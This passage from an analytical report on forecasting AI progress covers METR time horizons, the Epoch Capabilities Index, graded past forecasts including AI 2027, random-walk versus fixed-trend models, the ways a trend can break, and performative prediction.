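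Cotra doubts that METR can create enough long tasks to measure such horizons, so it may be impossible to find out which forecast was right. Time horizon may also stop being a meaningful measure. Several people can divide a month-long project, though they can't usefully share a small bug fix. An AI that reliably does 80-hour jobs might therefore complete far longer projects by splitting them up, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

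In January, Cotra also predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of the year. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 165.3 in early September and reaches about 170 by 31 December, so her forecast was close to the trend. It still looked good in the autumn, although another forecast she made on the same day had failed within weeks.

### How other forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a year and a half of forecasts, including Todd's own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded *AI 2027*, its own April 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The table combines results from both.

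| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | Much too slow |
| Todd, August 2025: score on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, August 2025: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
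| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, August 2025: time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On course in October | About right |
| Survey of forecasters: SWE-bench Verified | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: overall pace of progress | 100% of the scenario's pace | 70–90% by August 2026 | Too fast |

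Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. The four forecasts that were too slow mostly share one cause, so they don't count as four separate failures. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's early forecasts were about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Progress then followed the fast trend.

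Todd also mistakenly treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equal to a rise from 10 to 12. On the logistic curve behind Epoch AI's index, the same gain in ability moves one model from 2 to 4 percent, another from 10 to about 18, and a third from 50 to 67. A forecaster who expects equal percentage-point gains each year will underestimate progress in the middle of a benchmark's range, even if ability rises at a constant rate.

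*AI 2027* had the opposite problem, because it predicted that progress would accelerate. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised this to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, a development that the scenario placed one year after its start would take 16 months. Some developments, such as revenue growth, were ahead of the scenario. Its largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

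The scenario's creators graded it as too fast, but they still came to expect faster progress than before. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers had been late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because of METR's faster doubling times, and the August update moved it to November 2027.

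Other forecasters expected progress to return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. That slowdown hadn't appeared in Epoch AI's index by June 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster who had expected slightly slow progress in 2026 instead predicted a substantial increase in training compute, with large returns.

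Forecasts of how much AI would speed up its own development were also low. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that AI made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 2 times for Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the low end of its range equals the top of Greenblatt's. The top of METR's range matches the threefold speed-up that METR (2025) had described as a possible sign of truly transformative effects on research.

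These forecasts were probably too low, but METR's figure covers one company and has weaknesses. Infobae reports that METR warned progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look like a big acceleration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

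Some forecasts that assumed a steady trend did well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extended the trend on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on that test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, they had led by 20. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI, so AI had caught up on average but hadn't clearly overtaken the best people.

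### Does a shock fade or stay?

How far to trust a trend depends on what happens after an unusually good or bad year. One statistical model assumes that progress fluctuates around a fixed line:

score = starting score + slope × years + this year's shock

In this model, last year's shock has no effect on this year's score. The other model is a random walk with drift, which starts from wherever the last year ended:

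score = last year's score + slope + this year's shock

In the second model, every shock changes the score permanently. The two models match the first two responses to a disturbance described at the start of the report, a return to the old line and a permanent shift. If a typical yearly shock is 3 points, a forecast four years ahead is typically off by 3 points in the first model and by 6 in the second. The second error is 3 × √4 because four independent shocks accumulate but partly cancel.

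The two models also give different forecasts from the same data. If the trend line is at 160 and rises by 14 points a year, and a new AI system scores 163, the first model predicts 174 for next year because it treats the extra 3 points as a fluctuation. The second predicts 177 because it adds 14 to the latest score. The index is often uncertain by 3 points, and if the extra points came from an error in the benchmark scores, 174 is the better forecast.

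Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each past year, they estimated the slope from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The random walk predicted costs better on average than a fixed line, especially over short periods.

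They also showed how much an uncertain slope matters. If the forecaster estimates the slope from m years of changes and looks t years ahead, the typical error is:

typical error = yearly shock × √(t + t²/m)

The first term under the root comes from accumulated shocks, and the second comes from a small error in the estimated slope, which makes the forecast less accurate each year. The table applies this formula to yearly shocks of 3 points.

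| Years ahead | Fixed line, known slope | Random walk, known slope | Slope from 5 years of data | Slope from 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 13.7 | 19.0 |

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models covers less than two years, so the last column applies to AI, and even that may be optimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's data, good years tended to follow good years, and when this was ignored, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the real ones. Technologies that improved faster also had bigger shocks, typically about three quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI were similar, its shocks would be closer to 11 points than 3. The flat year after GPT-4 and the gain of about 16 points the following year are consistent with larger shocks, although progress since then has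 been much smoother.

A forecast that assumes steady growth can miss by many years if its growth rate is slightly wrong. In 2020, Cotra estimated that AI would reach artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most work as well as people, in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the assumptions held up, including steady growth in compute and in the efficiency of its use, but that the date now looks about twenty years too late. As a hypothetical example, if a goal requires a trillion times more effective compute, growth of 2.5-fold a year reaches it in 30 years and growth of fivefold a year reaches it in 17.

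Farmer and Lafond's results support using trends anyway. Several of the technologies went through sudden changes of trend, and the simple method still gave realistic error estimates. It worked better with 16 years of data than with 4, so old data remained useful. It gave solar panels only about a 5 percent chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013. But Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they hadn't clearly improved over the whole period. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in the 1960s wouldn't have known to leave it out.

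Basing forecasts on a measure other than time may not make them much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product the world had made. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is a reason for caution about the AI Futures Project's August forecast, which used time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, but each relies on recent growth continuing, so they could all be wrong together.

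### Seven ways a trend can break

The table lists what can make a steady-trend forecast fail, with an example of each from the earlier sections. "Too high" means the forecast predicts more progress than happens.

| What changes | Example | Direction of error | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of inputs | Halving the growth of compute cuts progress from 13.5 points a year to between 7 and 10 | Too high if growth slows, too low if it speeds up | Companies order fewer chips and data centres than the trend needs |
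| Training method | Reasoning models raised the yearly gain from 6 points to 14 | Too low | One model scores far above the expected range and rivals soon match it |
| The measure, through saturation | METR already had too few hard tasks for Opus 4.5 | Too high for scores, unclear for ability | Leading models get nearly full marks and error intervals widen |
| Research that reinforces itself | Ten doublings of efficiency could take 2.3 years instead of 5 | Too low, by more each year | Equal gains arrive sooner although staff and compute grow no faster |
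| Which models companies release | A four-month hold looks like a plateau and then a jump | Too high during the hold, often too low just after it | Staff or partners use a much better model than customers can |
| The equilibrium between companies | A false rumour can end a custom of waiting | Wrong release dates in either direction | One company breaks the custom and rivals follow |
| Binding rules | A 90-day wait could slow research by 16 to 50 percent | Too high | A law has a start date and an agency that can enforce it |

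The amount of warning before a trend breaks varies a lot. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a slowdown in compute growth should be visible early. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but that it changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

A new method may break a trend without warning. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests of today's models can't predict sudden breakthroughs. Better software around an existing model can also break a trend, without any new training. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5 percent of a set of software flaws. With a new set of tools, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first try and all of them with several tries.

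Changes can also cancel out. If compute growth halved while AI doubled the pace of research, the index might keep rising by about 14 points a year. The forecast would be right, but not for the reason the forecaster expected, and it would fail as soon as either change ended.

A trend can continue on a benchmark and still be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam compares estimated time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. The time horizons estimated from the capability index are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because METR times generally skilled people and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast, which would leave a factor of three or four. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June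 to October than the extended benchmark trend. Staff may have given better models harder and vaguer tasks, but anyone using the benchmark trend to predict how much office work AI will do should expect a large error.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of historical relationships to predict the effects of a new policy, because people would make different decisions under that policy. The same problem affects forecasts of AI releases. If companies usually spend 30 days testing a finished model before they release it, and a new law requires them to wait 60 days, they could test the model during the wait and release it only 30 days later than usual. A forecaster who added 60 days to the usual release date would predict a date 30 days too late.

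Publishing a forecast can itself change decisions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a respected forecast would alter the economy it described. Machine learning researchers now call this performative prediction, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). If a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may choose that road and fill it. If a video site puts a video at the top of the page because it predicts a viewer will like it, the viewer is more likely to click. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

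A forecast of rapid AI progress could slow that progress by persuading governments to impose limits, or speed it up by persuading investors to pay for more chips. Anthropic's safety threshold already depends partly on the company's own forecast. Nobody has measured how strongly AI progress responds to forecasts, but a simple example shows what is possible.

Suppose governments respond to a forecast of next year's gain on the index. If the forecast is 10 points or less, they do nothing and the index rises by 16. If it is 14 or more, they impose strict limits and the index rises by 8. Between 10 and 14, they tighten the limits gradually, so each extra point in the forecast lowers the gain by 2. Forecasts of 16 and 8 are then both wrong, because the first leads to strict limits and the second leads to none. A forecast of 12 is correct, because it leads to moderate limits and a gain of 12.

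In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon proved that at least one forecast will match the outcome it influences if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If outcomes are plotted against forecasts in a square, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

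Finding that forecast can be hard. A forecaster who starts with 11 sees a gain of 14, so the next forecast is 14, and the gain is then 8. A forecast of 8 is followed by a gain of 16, and a forecast of 16 by a gain of 8, so the forecasts alternate between 8 and 16 forever. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated correction settles down instead. It requires the outcome to respond weakly enough to the forecast, which in this example means that each extra point in the forecast would have to change the gain by less than one point.

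Sudden thresholds are worse. If governments do nothing for any forecast up to 12 and impose strict limits for anything higher, the index gains 16 after the lower forecasts and 8 after the higher ones, so no forecast can come true. If investors instead pay for more chips only when the forecast is above 12, and the index then gains 16 rather than 8, a forecast of either 8 or 16 will come true. Someone who had forecast 16 every year would have a perfect record, but it wouldn't show that rapid progress was inevitable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data that follow never contradict them.

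One remedy is to state which decisions a forecast assumes. Lifland and colleagues make their dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so an agreed slowdown wouldn't prove the dates wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends asking how the outlook would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. Such forecasts are more useful for choosing between policies but harder to score, because only one of the policies ever happens.

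### Averaging several scenarios

A forecaster may want to combine several kinds of failure in one forecast. In the table, the trend has a 50 percent chance of continuing, a 30 percent chance of doubling its pace and a 20 percent chance of falling back to the rate of the older models. The last column uses the rough rule that 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon.

| Scenario | Chance | Gain in a year | Growth of time horizon |
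|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 50% | 14 points | 7-fold |
| The pace doubles | 30% | 28 points | 49-fold |
| The old rate returns | 20% | 6 points | 2.3-fold |
| Average | | 16.6 points | 18-fold |

The average of 16.6 points is the best single forecast if large errors are especially bad, but it doesn't match any of the scenarios. A safety team that prepared for exactly 16.6 points would be underprepared if the pace doubled and would have overspent if the old rate returned. Todd's early forecasts had the same weakness, because a forecast halfway between two trends will be wrong whichever one holds.

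The average also depends on the scale. The average gain of 16.6 points corresponds to tenfold growth in the time horizon, but averaging the growth itself across the three scenarios gives 18-fold, because the fastest scenario dominates. The median is the continuing trend on either scale, at 14 points or 7-fold growth, but it doesn't reflect the 30 percent chance of much faster growth. Publishing all three scenarios with their probabilities loses the least information.

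It also makes the forecast easy to update. If the measured gain is typically off by 2.5 points, a 4-point rise in the index after three months raises the chance that the trend is continuing from 50 percent to about 65, and lowers the chance that the pace has doubled to 19. An 8-point rise after six months puts those chances at 91 and 3 percent. It therefore takes about six months of data, rather than three, to be fairly sure which of the three possibilities is right, assuming one of them is.

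### Why the simple trend is still a good default

The simple trend has failed badly at least once, in 2024, but forecasts of a return to the old pace were too slow, and *AI 2027*, which forecast an acceleration, was too fast. Epoch AI found that several more complicated curves predicted the index nearly as well as straight lines but implied different rates of growth, so adding complexity doesn't solve the problem. A straight line makes few assumptions, and anyone can check it.

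Reacting to every early sign would also cause many mistakes. If each of the seven signs in the earlier table had an independent 10 percent chance of being a false alarm in any year, at least one false alarm would appear in 52 percent of years. A forecaster who abandoned the trend each time would do so without cause about every other year.

When Claude Mythos Preview jumped above the trend in spring 2026, Todd argued that a single model should hardly change the best guess. He listed evidence that would be more convincing, such as an 80 percent time horizon of 6 hours for Mythos, more models above the trend, continued rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue and rising compute prices. Naam's version of METR's chart puts Mythos at only 4 hours. By October, however, Todd thought earlier forecasts had been too slow partly because they gave too little weight to further acceleration.

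Waiting for more evidence can also lead to errors. If Anthropic's pace doubled, a forecaster who kept the old slope was about 7 points too low after six months. Switching to the faster slope after a single jump would have produced an equally large overestimate if the pace had not changed. If the two errors are equally harmful and there is no other evidence, the choice depends only on which explanation is more likely. For a safety team, being unprepared for faster progress is probably worse than preparing too early. The team could reasonably publish a forecast based on the old slope, if it still thought that more likely, but plan for the faster one.

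Sarma and colleagues suggest making such decisions in advance by choosing observable triggers for rethinking a forecast. One of their examples is AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. Cotra's February post already described AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. These jobs would take people many weeks or months, but they were very precisely specified and the results weren't perfect. Anyone setting a trigger therefore also has to specify how messy the project must be and how good the result must be, or people will disagree about whether the trigger has been met.
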